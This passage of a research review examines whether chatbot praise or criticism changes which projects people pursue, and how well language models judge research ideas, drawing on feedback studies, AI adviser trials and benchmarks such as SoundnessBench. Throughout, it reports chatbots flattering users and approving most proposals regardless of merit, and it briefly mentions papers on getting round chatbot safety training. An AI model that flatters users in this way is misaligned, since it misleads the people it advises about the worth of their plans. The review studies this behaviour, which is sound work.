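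Models may agree with each other more than people do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, compared research ideas written by different AI systems. The two models gave exactly the same answer 82% of the time, compared with 44% for two people and about 64% for a person and a model. Much of the difference came from cases where one judge called two ideas equal and the other preferred one. Opposite answers were rare in all three pairings, at around 10% or less.

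Similar training gives good reason to expect some similarity between models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that developers use similar designs, train their models on overlapping collections of web pages with the same basic task of predicting text, and then adjust them in similar ways. If much of the writing on the web is enthusiastic about AI, models from several companies will probably produce similarly enthusiastic text.

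Models that give similar answers to open-ended requests may still differ in their judgments. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) cites earlier work in which more than seventy models answered such requests in strikingly similar ways. But when the 2026 study had models assess the risk of dealing with particular merchants, their ratings differed widely, with biases ranging from −0.33 to +0.77 points. People who ask chatbots what to work on may therefore get more uniform advice than people who ask chatbots to judge an idea they already have.

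### The same directions but different approaches

Models also favour certain kinds of ideas when they write their own research proposals. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with the papers that human researchers published in the same areas in 2026. In the literature they cited, the proposals resembled the human papers about 26% as closely as the human papers resembled one another. In their ideas, the figure was about 18%.

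Models' proposals could cover a narrow range of topics when nobody assigned one. The researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write as many proposals on automated research as there were human papers. The human papers covered 200 kinds of task, while the proposals written without an assigned topic covered 36. Showing the model a list of the area's common topics and how crowded each was raised the number only to 39. Assigning a topic to each proposal raised it to 125, and also letting the model consult earlier proposals raised it to 192. This suggests that people can avoid much of the concentration by bringing their own topic, but not if they ask a chatbot for one.

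Even with good coverage of topics, the models seldom arrived at the concrete approaches that people took. One of the human papers dealt with language models that are divided into many specialised parts, called experts, and lose time whenever they have to fetch an expert from slower memory. Its authors retrained the component that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. A proposal by Qwen3.8-27B identified the same problem but left the model unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need next. (Another proposal by the same model did match the human approach.)

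In machine learning systems research, Llama 4 Scout's free-choice proposals matched the problem of 7% of the human papers and the motivation of 18%, but the approach of fewer than 1%. Part of this drop occurs because an approach is more specific than a problem. The human papers also matched one another less often on the approach (4% of the time) than on the problem (28%). For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the drop was steeper than the difference in specificity would explain.

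Proposals that differ from what people went on to do could be overlooked opportunities, so Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate a sample of proposals and human papers without being told the source. On a scale of 0 to 100, the reviewers rated the expected success of proposals with no human counterpart at 47, proposals with a counterpart at 54, and the human papers at 71. The comparison favours the papers because they came from finished work that had found something worth publishing. Reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from an AI, so prejudice may have affected the ratings despite the blinding. Still, the ratings give little reason to think the models had found good directions that people had missed.

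### Could the shared preference be right?

Good judges of ideas should mostly agree, as good doctors should when they examine the same patient. If virus research really is better on average than survey research, models that rate it higher are correct, and their users benefit from following those ratings.

Some evidence suggests that the best current models judge ideas much as experts do. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-written research ideas, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts, so by this measure it agreed with them as closely as they agreed with one another, except on whether the ideas were technically sound.

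Other comparisons are less favourable. The 14 models in *Ideation Arena* (2026) matched experts' preferences between research proposals only 60% to 73% of the time. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), no model's ratings correlated with scientists' ratings above 0.35, and the models rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones. That study used older models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, which may explain some of the gap. Experts and models can also favour the same fashionable ideas, so even close agreement between them wouldn't show that a model's verdict predicts how a project will turn out.

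The salary test is the hardest of these results to explain as good judgement, because the models correctly estimated that AI jobs paid more but put the advantage at several times the recorded figure. With other shared preferences, too, the models may pick the better kind of project but exaggerate how much better it is, which would draw in people who would have done better with their own alternative.

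None of these studies followed users to see which ideas they pursued. Trabelsi and colleagues leave the effect on people's decisions to future work, the articles in Thelwall's study were already published, and nobody had to act on the choices in Trehan and Chopra's pairs. The tilt could also matter less in conversation than in these tests, because a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user may outweigh it. It should most influence people who ask an open question or present two ideas without saying which they prefer. Asking neutrally is a sensible precaution against flattery, but it may leave the engineer more exposed to the tilt. She could check for this by describing the microphone in two separate conversations, once with "machine learning" in the title and once without.

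## Does encouragement or discouragement change what people pursue?

A chatbot that flatters its users, or favours machine learning over old records, changes what people work on only if they act on its replies. Researchers could test this directly by finding people who are deciding whether to start a project of their own and having a chatbot give them all the same verdict for the same reasons, worded warmly for half of them and coldly for the rest. A year later, they would count how many in each half had started. A second version could keep the wording constant and vary the verdict.

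As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study. If 50% of people went ahead after reading the cold wording and 55% did after reading the warm wording, a study would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The existing evidence comes from experiments that vary something else about an AI, and from older studies of how people respond to other people's verdicts.

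### The nearest experiments with AI

Lu and colleagues reviewed 112 articles on AI and entrepreneurship published between 2023 and July 2026. Their discussion of how founders commit to or abandon an idea covers cheaper prototypes, information overload and inflated confidence, but describes no experiment that varied an AI's tone and then tracked what founders did.

*Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners* (Just, 2025), a registered trial, comes closest to varying encouragement and discouragement. Participants discuss an idea with a supportive, critical, balanced or plain chatbot. The outcomes are the changes in their ratings of the idea and in their confidence in those ratings. The plan was for about 800 evaluations by people who work in the idea's field and 150 by business students. The trial could show whether a supportive chatbot makes an idea look better, but participants are judging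 the idea for a study and don't have to commit to working on it.

Other trials involve people with real ventures but vary whether those people use AI at all. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) gives half of a group of entrepreneurs in Kampala an AI mentor. *The effect of Generative AI on Early Stage Business Ideas* (Contreras and Leatherbee, 2025) studies engineering students who are starting businesses. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025) randomly varies how much founders in an eight-week programme learn about AI and how strongly the programme encourages them to use it. Because founders are encouraged to use AI, not to pursue a particular idea, the trial provides little evidence about what happens when AI praises a founder's idea.

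Studies that vary an AI's manner have mostly measured opinions and feelings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people discussed everyday tasks with versions of an AI that ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic. They rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness and the most sycophantic one 4.47. The versions also differed in how they shifted people's opinions. People's confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, but the rise did not differ significantly between versions.

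A trial of an AI agent that helped people reflect on their day shows why it matters to randomise praise. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports that the agent praised some participants in 24% of its turns and others in 73%. Those who received more praise had more doubts about their careers, but this was because the agent gave more praise to people who were doubtful at the start. The link disappeared once the researchers accounted for those initial doubts. They also ran 48 tests of whether features of a day's conversation predicted how people felt that evening, and found no reliable link. A large daily effect of praise on mood is therefore unlikely, though the tests could have missed a small one. Mood on a single evening is also a poor guide to whether someone will start a company.

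### What feedback does to performance

Psychologists have studied feedback from people for about a century. Kluger and DeNisi combined the results in 1996 in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, using 607 effect sizes based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 66% of it. But in more than a third of cases, performance got worse.

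The typical effect size came from only about 39 observations, but chance could not explain all of these failures. Whether the feedback was positive or negative could not explain them all either, so we cannot assume that praise improves people's work and criticism damages it. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works by directing attention, and that it becomes less useful as attention moves from the task towards the self. If they are right, telling the engineer that her microphone will pick up fan noise should help her more than telling her that she has a rare mind or that she isn't cut out for hardware.

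Most of this research is about how well people do a task that someone else has set them, but the engineer has to choose her own. Feedback could easily improve her work on the microphone while making her less keen to continue, or the reverse, so evidence about what people choose to pursue has to come from people who were free to stop.

### Inventors who were told to stop

Thomas Åstebro, Scott Jeffrey and Gordon Adomdza surveyed independent inventors whom experts had advised to give up. In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, they describe the advice as very good at distinguishing inventions that would fail from those that wouldn't. Even so, 29% of the inventors kept spending money on their projects and 51% kept spending time on them.

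These figures can be used to argue that discouragement changes what people pursue or that it doesn't. Half of the inventors kept working despite a clear warning, but the other half stopped, and about seven in ten of all the inventors stopped spending money on their projects. The survey doesn't show how many stopped because of the advice, since inventors often abandon projects anyway and there was no comparison group of similar inventors who received no advice.

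After the advice, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, but inventors' overconfidence in their own judgement made no difference to their spending. Inventors who had spent more before the advice also spent more after it, and one who had already put in $10,000 typically put in another $10,000. The researchers interpret this as sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue with something because of what it has already cost. Some of this spending could be sensible, since an inventor who has paid for a prototype may have less left to pay before the product is ready. Inventors with more money or more faith in their ideas would also spend more both before and after the advice.

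*Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, a related thesis by Adomdza on inventors who consulted a Canadian evaluation agency, found that the longer people had worked on an invention, the more they discounted the experts' advice. An illusion of control, the belief that one can influence chance outcomes, also made people more likely to continue. A chatbot may therefore have much more influence over an engineer who had her idea this morning than over one who has been building microphones for two years.

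### Founders who learned their rank

The best evidence that a discouraging verdict makes people quit comes from competitions in which new companies present their plans to judges. In *Learning from Feedback*, Howell (2021) compared competitions that privately told founders their rank with competitions that did not. In a working version of the paper, 34 of the 87 competitions told founders their rank.

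Howell compared only founders who had lost. In competitions that kept ranks secret, low-ranked losers might give up more often than high-ranked ones because their companies were worse. Howell therefore measured how much larger the gap between the two groups was when founders knew their rank. Suppose that 60% of low-ranked losers and 50% of high-ranked losers abandon their companies when ranks are secret, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the figures are 66% and 48% when founders know their rank, the gap is 18 points, and the extra 8 points are the estimated effect of the feedback.

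Howell found that negative feedback made founders about 13% more likely to abandon their companies. If 60 in 100 founders would have given up anyway, about 8 more would do so after negative feedback. The effect appeared quickly and was twice as large among women. It was also larger when the rank was a more precise signal of quality, and smaller for mature companies and risky ones.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A 2017 draft of *Learning from Feedback*, which used 96 competitions, estimated the increase at about 26%, double the later figure. The design also can't fully separate discouragement from encouragement, because founders near the bottom and founders just short of a prize both received a rank, and the estimate combines their reactions. In the invented example, 2 of the 8 extra points come from high-ranked losers, who learned they had done fairly well and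 stayed in business a little more often.

The ranks had no tone and came without reasons, but they still changed whether people continued. This fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that a chatbot's endorsement affected people's judgements of a quarrel while the warmth of its wording did not. But the ranks were also accurate enough to be worth following. In an earlier draft, *Learning and Success in Entrepreneurship*, Howell (2016) reports that they predicted which companies later succeeded. Founders who responded to the ranks were learning something true, and they might not respond in the same way to feedback from a source with a worse record, or one whose record they didn't know.

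### Ratings in design contests

Ratings can also change how people work on the projects they keep. Daniel Gross studied this in *Performance feedback in competitive product development*, using a large sample of online logo design contests in which the client pays only the winner. Clients can rate entries while the contest is open, so designers learn what the client thinks before deciding whether to submit another.

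Gross found that rating designers' entries during a contest reduced participation but improved the quality of later entries. Designers with poor ratings have reason to leave because someone else will probably win, while those with good ratings know which design to develop. Gross's simulations suggested that contests with feedback produce more high-quality designs overall, despite receiving fewer entries.

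This is a good argument for honest ratings, at least where people can move on easily, as a designer can by entering another contest that afternoon. But a poor rating in these contests is unusually informative, because it comes from the person who will choose the winner. If a chatbot calls the engineer's microphone mediocre, that judgment doesn't come from the farmer who would buy one, and it doesn't mean that a rival has a better device.

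### Why those who persist look strong

Two studies of research grants seem to conflict. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young scientists in the Netherlands who scored just above the line for an early grant with those of almost equal merit who scored just below it. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding as the losers, a difference of about €180,000. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for further grants less often.

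*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) made a similar comparison among young applicants to the US National Institutes of Health. A narrow rejection increased a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the agency's records by more than 10%. But the rejected scientists who stayed later published more influential work than the narrow winners. The researchers consider this consistent with the idea that getting through a setback makes people stronger.

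Selection could produce this pattern even if rejection made nobody stronger. Imagine 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers. Half of each group are strong scientists, with a 20% chance of producing a major paper, and half are weaker, with a 10% chance. The winners all stay and produce 15 major papers on average, a rate of 15%. Among the losers, 20 of the weaker scientists leave, and the remaining 80 produce 13 major papers on average, a rate of about 16%. The remaining losers have a higher rate than the winners only because some weaker scientists left, and the losers as a group produce two fewer major papers than if everyone had stayed.

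Wang, Jones and Wang allowed for this by removing some of the least successful winners, to match the extra departures among the losers. In the invented example, removing 20 weaker winners would make the two rates equal. In the real data, the rejected scientists still did better after this adjustment, so something beyond selection may have helped them, such as working harder, changing topic or moving to stronger collaborators. However, the result applies to those who stayed. Some rejected scientists leave, and nobody observes what they would have done, so it would be poor advice to reject young scientists for their own good.

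Both grant studies found that an early rejection makes some people stop trying. Neither separates the effect of discouragement from the effect of going without the money. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the winners' later funding came from work the first grant had paid for, which makes it more plausible that the decision itself mattered. But unlike praise from a chatbot, a grant also goes on the applicant's CV, where later reviewers can see it.

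The same selection problem affects a recent claim that discouragement motivates founders. North Carolina State University's *Want Entrepreneurs to Work Harder?* describes three studies by Tim Michaelis and colleagues, published in 2026. In the first, the researchers asked some of 423 entrepreneurs whether anyone had ever told them they would fail. The 103 who recalled being told this were more committed to their businesses than the others. The second study, of 579 entrepreneurs, found a similar pattern, although only 56 recalled being told they would fail. In the third, 417 entrepreneurs answered monthly surveys for three months, and those more eager to prove doubters wrong reported more persistence.

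These studies included only people who were still entrepreneurs, so they left out anyone who gave up after hearing that they would fail. Committed founders may also meet more doubters because they talk about their plans to more people, or they may remember the doubters better. Some people probably work harder to prove a critic wrong, but these studies can't show whether discouragement makes more founders determined than it drives away.

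### AI feedback on 31,000 papers

Two large field experiments have given people AI feedback on their own work and tracked what they did next. In the larger one, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 31,020 preprints, papers that scientists had posted online before journal publication. They randomly chose 15,542 of them and emailed their authors a link to AI-written comments on the manuscript, suggestions for its title and a grammar check. Scientists whose papers were not chosen received no email.

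Over the next month, papers in the feedback group gained one more revision per 200 papers than the others, a rise of 12.55%, or about 78 extra revisions across the group. The effect is small partly because few authors revise a preprint in any given month, and partly because the average includes authors who never opened the link. If anything, the extra revisions seemed to be more often changes of substance than corrections of grammar.

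The response came mainly from authors who probably get less feedback from colleagues. Revisions rose by 18.9% among those earlier in their careers and by 19.9% where none of the contacted authors worked in a country with English as an official language. More established authors showed no clear response. This comparison is only suggestive, because the effect may be similar in both groups even if it was detectable in only one. Among authors who had hardly used AI in their writing before, those who received the feedback also used slightly more AI in papers they posted over the following year.

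So unsolicited comments from an AI can lead people to do more work on their own projects. But the authors had already chosen their topics, done the research and posted the results, and revising a paper is a much smaller decision than starting one. The experiment also compared sending feedback with sending nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that any email might have reminded some authors about an unfinished draft, although they think the substantive changes make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. They did not vary how warm or critical the comments were.

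### Kenyan businesses with an AI adviser

The other experiment is closer to the decisions a founder makes. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms, food stalls and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 years old and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly gave 322 of them an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the other 318 a standard business guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used. They then surveyed all the owners about revenue and profit four times over about two months.

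The adviser ran on GPT-4, with instructions about the kinds of business it would serve. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, explaining the benefits of each and how to carry it out. Owners could type a number to get more detail about a suggestion. One owner asked about changing a restaurant's menu, and another asked what else a milk seller could stock. About a fifth of questions were about starting a new kind of business.

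On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on performance. But the results differed between businesses that were performing above and below the median before the experiment, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance.

| Businesses | Effect of the AI adviser, in standard deviations | Approximate change in revenue or profit | Chance of so large a difference if the adviser had no effect |
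|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | None detectable | 36% |
| Weaker at the start | −0.09 | 8% lower | 0.7% |
| Stronger at the start | 0.19 | 15% higher | 7% |

The harm to weaker businesses has stronger statistical support than the benefit to better-performing ones. The appendix to the published version corrects for the number of comparisons the researchers made. After that correction, the harm and the difference between the two groups remain significant, while the benefit falls a little further short of significance.

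Otis and colleagues then looked for the cause in 4,810 messages to the adviser and in the owners' own descriptions of what they had changed. Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions in similar numbers. A program trained to distinguish the two groups could not do so from their questions or from the adviser's answers. Owners in both groups received about two dozen suggestions each and acted on some of them, but the two groups chose different ones.

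Among weaker owners without the adviser, 39% mentioned cutting prices or paying for advertising. The adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points, though the true increase could be anywhere from 1 to 23 points. If lower prices don't attract enough new customers, revenue falls. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their own business. One found another power source for blackouts, and the owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories.

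The same advice could produce opposite results, depending on which suggestions a business owner follows. Suppose an owner receives 24 suggestions, of which eight would each raise profit by 5%, eight would do nothing and eight would each lower it by 5%. An owner who picks three at random gains nothing on average. One who can recognise three good ones gains about 15%, and one who is drawn to three bad ones loses about as much.

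This explanation is plausible, but Otis and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results. In the first version of the paper, they attributed the weaker owners' losses to their asking for help with harder problems, then dropped that explanation after further analysis of the messages. How new AI was to the participants is also unclear. According to the appendix, 38% of the owners without the adviser already used ChatGPT at least once a week, but in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers wrote that 80% of participants had never used any such tool. If the appendix is right, some of the comparison group were probably getting AI advice anyway, and the experiment may understate both the gains and the losses.

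The experiment didn't isolate the effect of tone. Owners with the adviser received at once information, a plan for each suggestion, regular reminders to use the tool and any encouragement in its wording, and the researchers didn't give anyone a colder adviser for comparison. They measured business performance, and most participants were improving an existing business, so a fall in profit doesn't mean that anyone dropped a good idea or pursued a bad one for longer.

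An adviser that explains the benefits of every suggestion doesn't help the user choose between them. The stronger owners in the experiment seem to have judged the suggestions themselves. A weaker owner might have gained more from an adviser that discouraged price cuts than from one that was equally positive about all 24 ideas. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same suggestions and varying only whether the adviser mentions the drawbacks. In the experiment on preprints, the less established authors responded most to AI feedback. This is a reason for caution, because people who are more responsive to advice gain from it only if they can tell which parts to follow.

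### From human verdicts to a chatbot's

Founders and designers in these studies had good reason to take the verdicts seriously, because the judges' ranks predicted success and the clients in the logo contests decided who got paid. A chatbot has no such standing, so people may give its opinion less weight. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment by Osborne and Bailey in which people rated the same personal advice as less authentic and less effective when they believed an AI had written it. *The Future of Feedback* (2026) raises the possibility that learners will also find an AI's praise less authentic, which could weaken its effect on their motivation.

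Discouragement may lose less of its force than encouragement, because chatbots give it less often. Suppose again that a chatbot praises 90% of the ideas that would succeed and 80% of those that would fail, and that an engineer puts her microphone's chance of success at 10% and needs at least 8% to go ahead. If the chatbot praises the idea, Bayes' rule raises her estimate only to 11.1%, which doesn't change her decision. If it withholds praise, which it does for 10% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, her estimate falls to 5.3% and she stops. A lukewarm reply therefore affects someone who knows how generous chatbots are more than praise does. But she should give it that weight only if it depends on the merits of the idea. If the chatbot was lukewarm because she sounded doubtful, she learns nothing new from its reply.

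People ask for opinions earlier when asking takes less effort. Founders had to prepare a plan before any judge would rank it, but a chatbot will comment on an idea that is a minute old, before the engineer has spent any money or told anyone. Inventors who had already spent money were slow to stop, and the results for young companies and for inventors with little time invested suggest that people are easiest to discourage at this early stage. They may be easy to encourage too, but because of the hot stove effect, mistaken encouragement is more likely to be corrected later. Because asking is easy, people can also ask again until they like the answer, which a founder can't do with a panel of judges. That would protect some people from a discouraging reply, but others would get praise only because they kept asking.

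A chatbot's verdict is also private. That need not weaken its effect, since founders in Howell's study learned their ranks privately and still responded. But privacy removes some of the social pressure that comes with human advice. An engineer can drop an idea after talking to a chatbot without explaining herself to anyone, and friends who disagree won't hear about it in time to object. She may also feel less need to prove a chatbot wrong than to prove a relative wrong. If defiance keeps some founders going, discouragement from an AI may provoke less of it.

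The founders and inventors received one verdict, but someone with a project may consult the same chatbot every day, and it is easy to mistake its similar replies for independent opinions. If the engineer hears the lukewarm verdict in three separate conversations and counts each as new evidence, her estimate falls from 10% to about 1.4%. At that level, even a weekend with a borrowed recorder in a grain bin no longer looks worthwhile. Three rounds of praise, counted the same way, would raise her estimate only to 13.7%.

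## Can language models tell good ideas from bad ones?

If the engineer drops her microphone idea because a chatbot was lukewarm about it, she may have learned something, or she may have given up a good idea for no reason. It depends on whether the chatbot is lukewarm more often about bad ideas than about good ones. Following an adviser who can tell the difference is ordinary learning, even if the adviser is often wrong, but following one who can't is no better than choosing which ideas to drop by flipping a coin.

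Suppose 1,000 people each have an idea, and 100 of the ideas are good. A chatbot praises 95% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones, which comes to 95 good ideas and 720 bad ones. An idea it praises has a 95 in 815 chance of being good, or about 12%, which is hardly more than the 10% chance for any idea. The chatbot criticises the other 5 good ideas and 180 bad ones, so an idea it criticises has a 5 in 185 chance of being good, or about 3%. Its criticism is rare, but again much more informative than its praise.

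The microphone was worth 100 if it succeeded and cost 8 to try. If all 1,000 ideas have those payoffs and everyone the chatbot criticises gives up, the 180 people with bad ideas save 8 each and the 5 with good ideas each miss a gain of 92. Together they are 980 better off. A chatbot that criticised 185 ideas at random could use exactly the same words, but 18 or 19 of those ideas would be good, and the group would end up about 370 worse off.

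### Sound and unsound research proposals

Real models have error rates close to those of the invented chatbot. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 proposals based on papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the 12, turn each paper into a proposal that included the hypothesis and planned experiments but not the results. All 12 models then judged whether the experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The researchers counted a proposal as sound if the conference's reviewers had given the paper high marks for soundness, and as unsound if the marks were low. They left out papers with marks in between.

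On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. The researchers then gave the models a stricter instruction, to judge a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong. The table shows the approval rates under each instruction. The last two columns apply Bayes' rule to those rates, assuming a proposal has a 10% chance of being sound before the model judges it.

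| Model and instruction | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Chance of being sound after approval | Chance of being sound after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 12.1% | 3.4% |
| Average of 12, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 19.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | Never approves | 10.0% |
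| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 13.1% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 21.0% | 4.9% |

Asking a chatbot to be harsh, an obvious remedy for flattery, changes which of its verdicts are informative. With the standard instruction, a rejection from the average model is a bad sign and an approval means little. With the strict instruction, an approval means more, but a rejection lowers the chance that a proposal is good only from 10% to about 8%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal when told to be strict, which made its verdicts uninformative, while Claude Opus 4.6 became better at telling good proposals from bad ones. An engineer who asks for brutal honesty can't tell which of these has happened, and she could easily give up over a rejection that the model would have given any proposal.

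The reviewers had read whole papers, so they may have marked some down for weak results that no one could have foreseen from the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound and about 91% of those they judged sound.

Models detect glaring faults. When the researchers planted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment in 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It has trouble detecting subtler flaws, which are probably the ones a proposal's author is most likely to miss.

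Models seem to have a similar bias against calling an idea "not novel". *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that the bias was strong, and that models credited ideas with some new aspect even when they had none.

But soundness and novelty are only part of an idea's worth. The engineer's test of a microphone could be sound even if no farmer would buy the microphone.

### Predicting which idea will work

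Reviewers' marks are opinions, so a better test of a model's judgement is whether it can predict what happens when someone tries the idea. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training. Both methods in a pair had been run on the same set of tests, and the winner was the one that did better on most of them. The researchers removed the results from the descriptions and asked models to pick the winner.

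They also built a system for the task by training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and giving it a tool that finds and summarises related papers. On 1,585 new pairs, it picked the winner 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 without the training was right about half the time.

The researchers then compared the system with 25 specialists in language processing, using 45 pairs from the specialists' own topics. Five specialists judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance. The system was right on 64.4%. The difference is only seven pairs (29 against 22), so the size of the system's lead is uncertain. When only the best specialist on each topic was counted, chosen after the answers were known, the specialists were right on 60.0%.

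Wen and colleagues describe untrained models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring makes this hard to judge. They showed the models each pair of ideas in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, while picking an idea at random and choosing it in both orders would score 50%. If GPT-4.1 made the same choice in both orders on 70% of the pairs, for example, a score of 51% would mean it was right on nearly three-quarters of those. The specialists saw each pair only once, so they would have scored 50% by guessing, and the trained system beat them under a stricter rule.

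A system can do well on such a test by learning a shortcut, for instance that the newer method usually wins. The researchers looked for several:

- The system was about as accurate when the older method had won as when the newer one had.
- It slightly favoured longer descriptions.
- Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods did not noticeably lower its accuracy.

They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, of which 289 were suitable for testing. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the suspected feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. So surface features probably influence the system, but most of its accuracy remains without them. The system did worst with methods that were more complex or specialised than their rivals but less effective.

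The hardest test used 33 pairs built from unpublished projects, so no model could have read about them. The system was right on 21 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive on its own.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models. The pairs came from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a particular task. GPT-5 was right in both orders on 61.1% of the pairs, well above the 25% expected from coin tosses. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, reached 77.1% after training on past results. But much of what it learned apparently applied only to language processing. On other tasks, such as predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5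 did on those tasks.

One version of the small model had also been trained to explain its choices. It was right on 71% of the pairs, but its explanations were often empty. For instance, it would write that one idea was better because it was more recent, when neither description had a date. An engineer who trusted this model only when its reasons held up would have rejected some good predictions, though checking a chatbot's reasons is usually sensible.

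These experiments show that models can learn to predict which ideas will work, at least where thousands of earlier attempts have clear scores. Machine learning has such records because its researchers run the same standard tests. Nobody has a comparable record of devices for grain stores and how well each one sold. The engineer's chatbot also hasn't had the special training, so GPT-5's 61.1% is probably a better guide than 77% to what an ordinary model could do in 2025, though newer models may do better.

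### Early ratings and finished projects

People find it just as hard to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher was assigned an idea and could change details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Other experts then wrote 181 reviews of the projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

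Experts had rated the same ideas before anyone carried them out. The table compares the average ratings, all on scales from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

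The AI ideas lost significantly more of their early rating than the human ideas did on all four measures. It is less clear whether they ended up worse. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty. But four or five reviewers read each project, and if the person carrying it out had bad luck, all of them would have given it lower scores. Counting each project once is fairer, and then none of the differences was significant. The people given AI ideas also spent about 19 fewer hours on them than the people given human ideas spent on theirs.

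Human experts gave both sets of ratings, so the early enthusiasm for the AI ideas was a human mistake. The early ratings of individual ideas also correlated only weakly with the later ones in most cases, and among the AI ideas, those that had excited experts most tended to excite reviewers less once someone had carried them out. Reviewers often disagree even about finished papers, which would weaken any such correlation. Still, a chatbot that can't pick out the best ideas from a description is failing at something that is hard for experts too.

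The ban on changing the method may have disadvantaged ideas that needed a second attempt. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with, because researchers revise it as results come in. For 26 such ideas, they compared the version the researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten cases, and access to related papers didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites might have worked, but the researchers had experimental results to support their version, and someone reading only the text can't know what they learned from those results.

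### Why citations are a poor measure of worth

Trying out thousands of ideas is expensive, so some researchers train models to predict how many citations a paper will get. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. They trained a model to pick the more cited paper using the titles, abstracts and publication dates. The model saw each test pair in both orders and picked correctly both times for 82.7% of pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training.

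These scores are higher than those for predicting which method works, but the task is easier in at least one way, because the abstract of a finished paper usually reports the results. GPT-5.4 may also have learned from its training data which papers became famous. That is less of a worry for the specially trained model, which scored 83.1% on papers published after the period its training pairs covered.

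The bigger problem is that the models learn to predict citations. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the number of citations it can expect. Researchers tend to cite work they use, so citations are some evidence that a paper is useful. But researchers also cite papers to refute them, and a paper on a crowded topic has more people available to cite it. In a sample answer that Tong and colleagues print, their model uses the publication dates, the popularity of the topics and "citation momentum". This is a sensible way to predict citations, but if the engineer used it to choose a project, it would steer her towards topics that many people already work on.

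Citations also leave out much of what makes a project worthwhile. A study of old harvest records might help hundreds of farmers store their grain better even if no academic cites it. And only finished papers can collect citations, so a model trained on citations has no data on the good ideas that people dropped.

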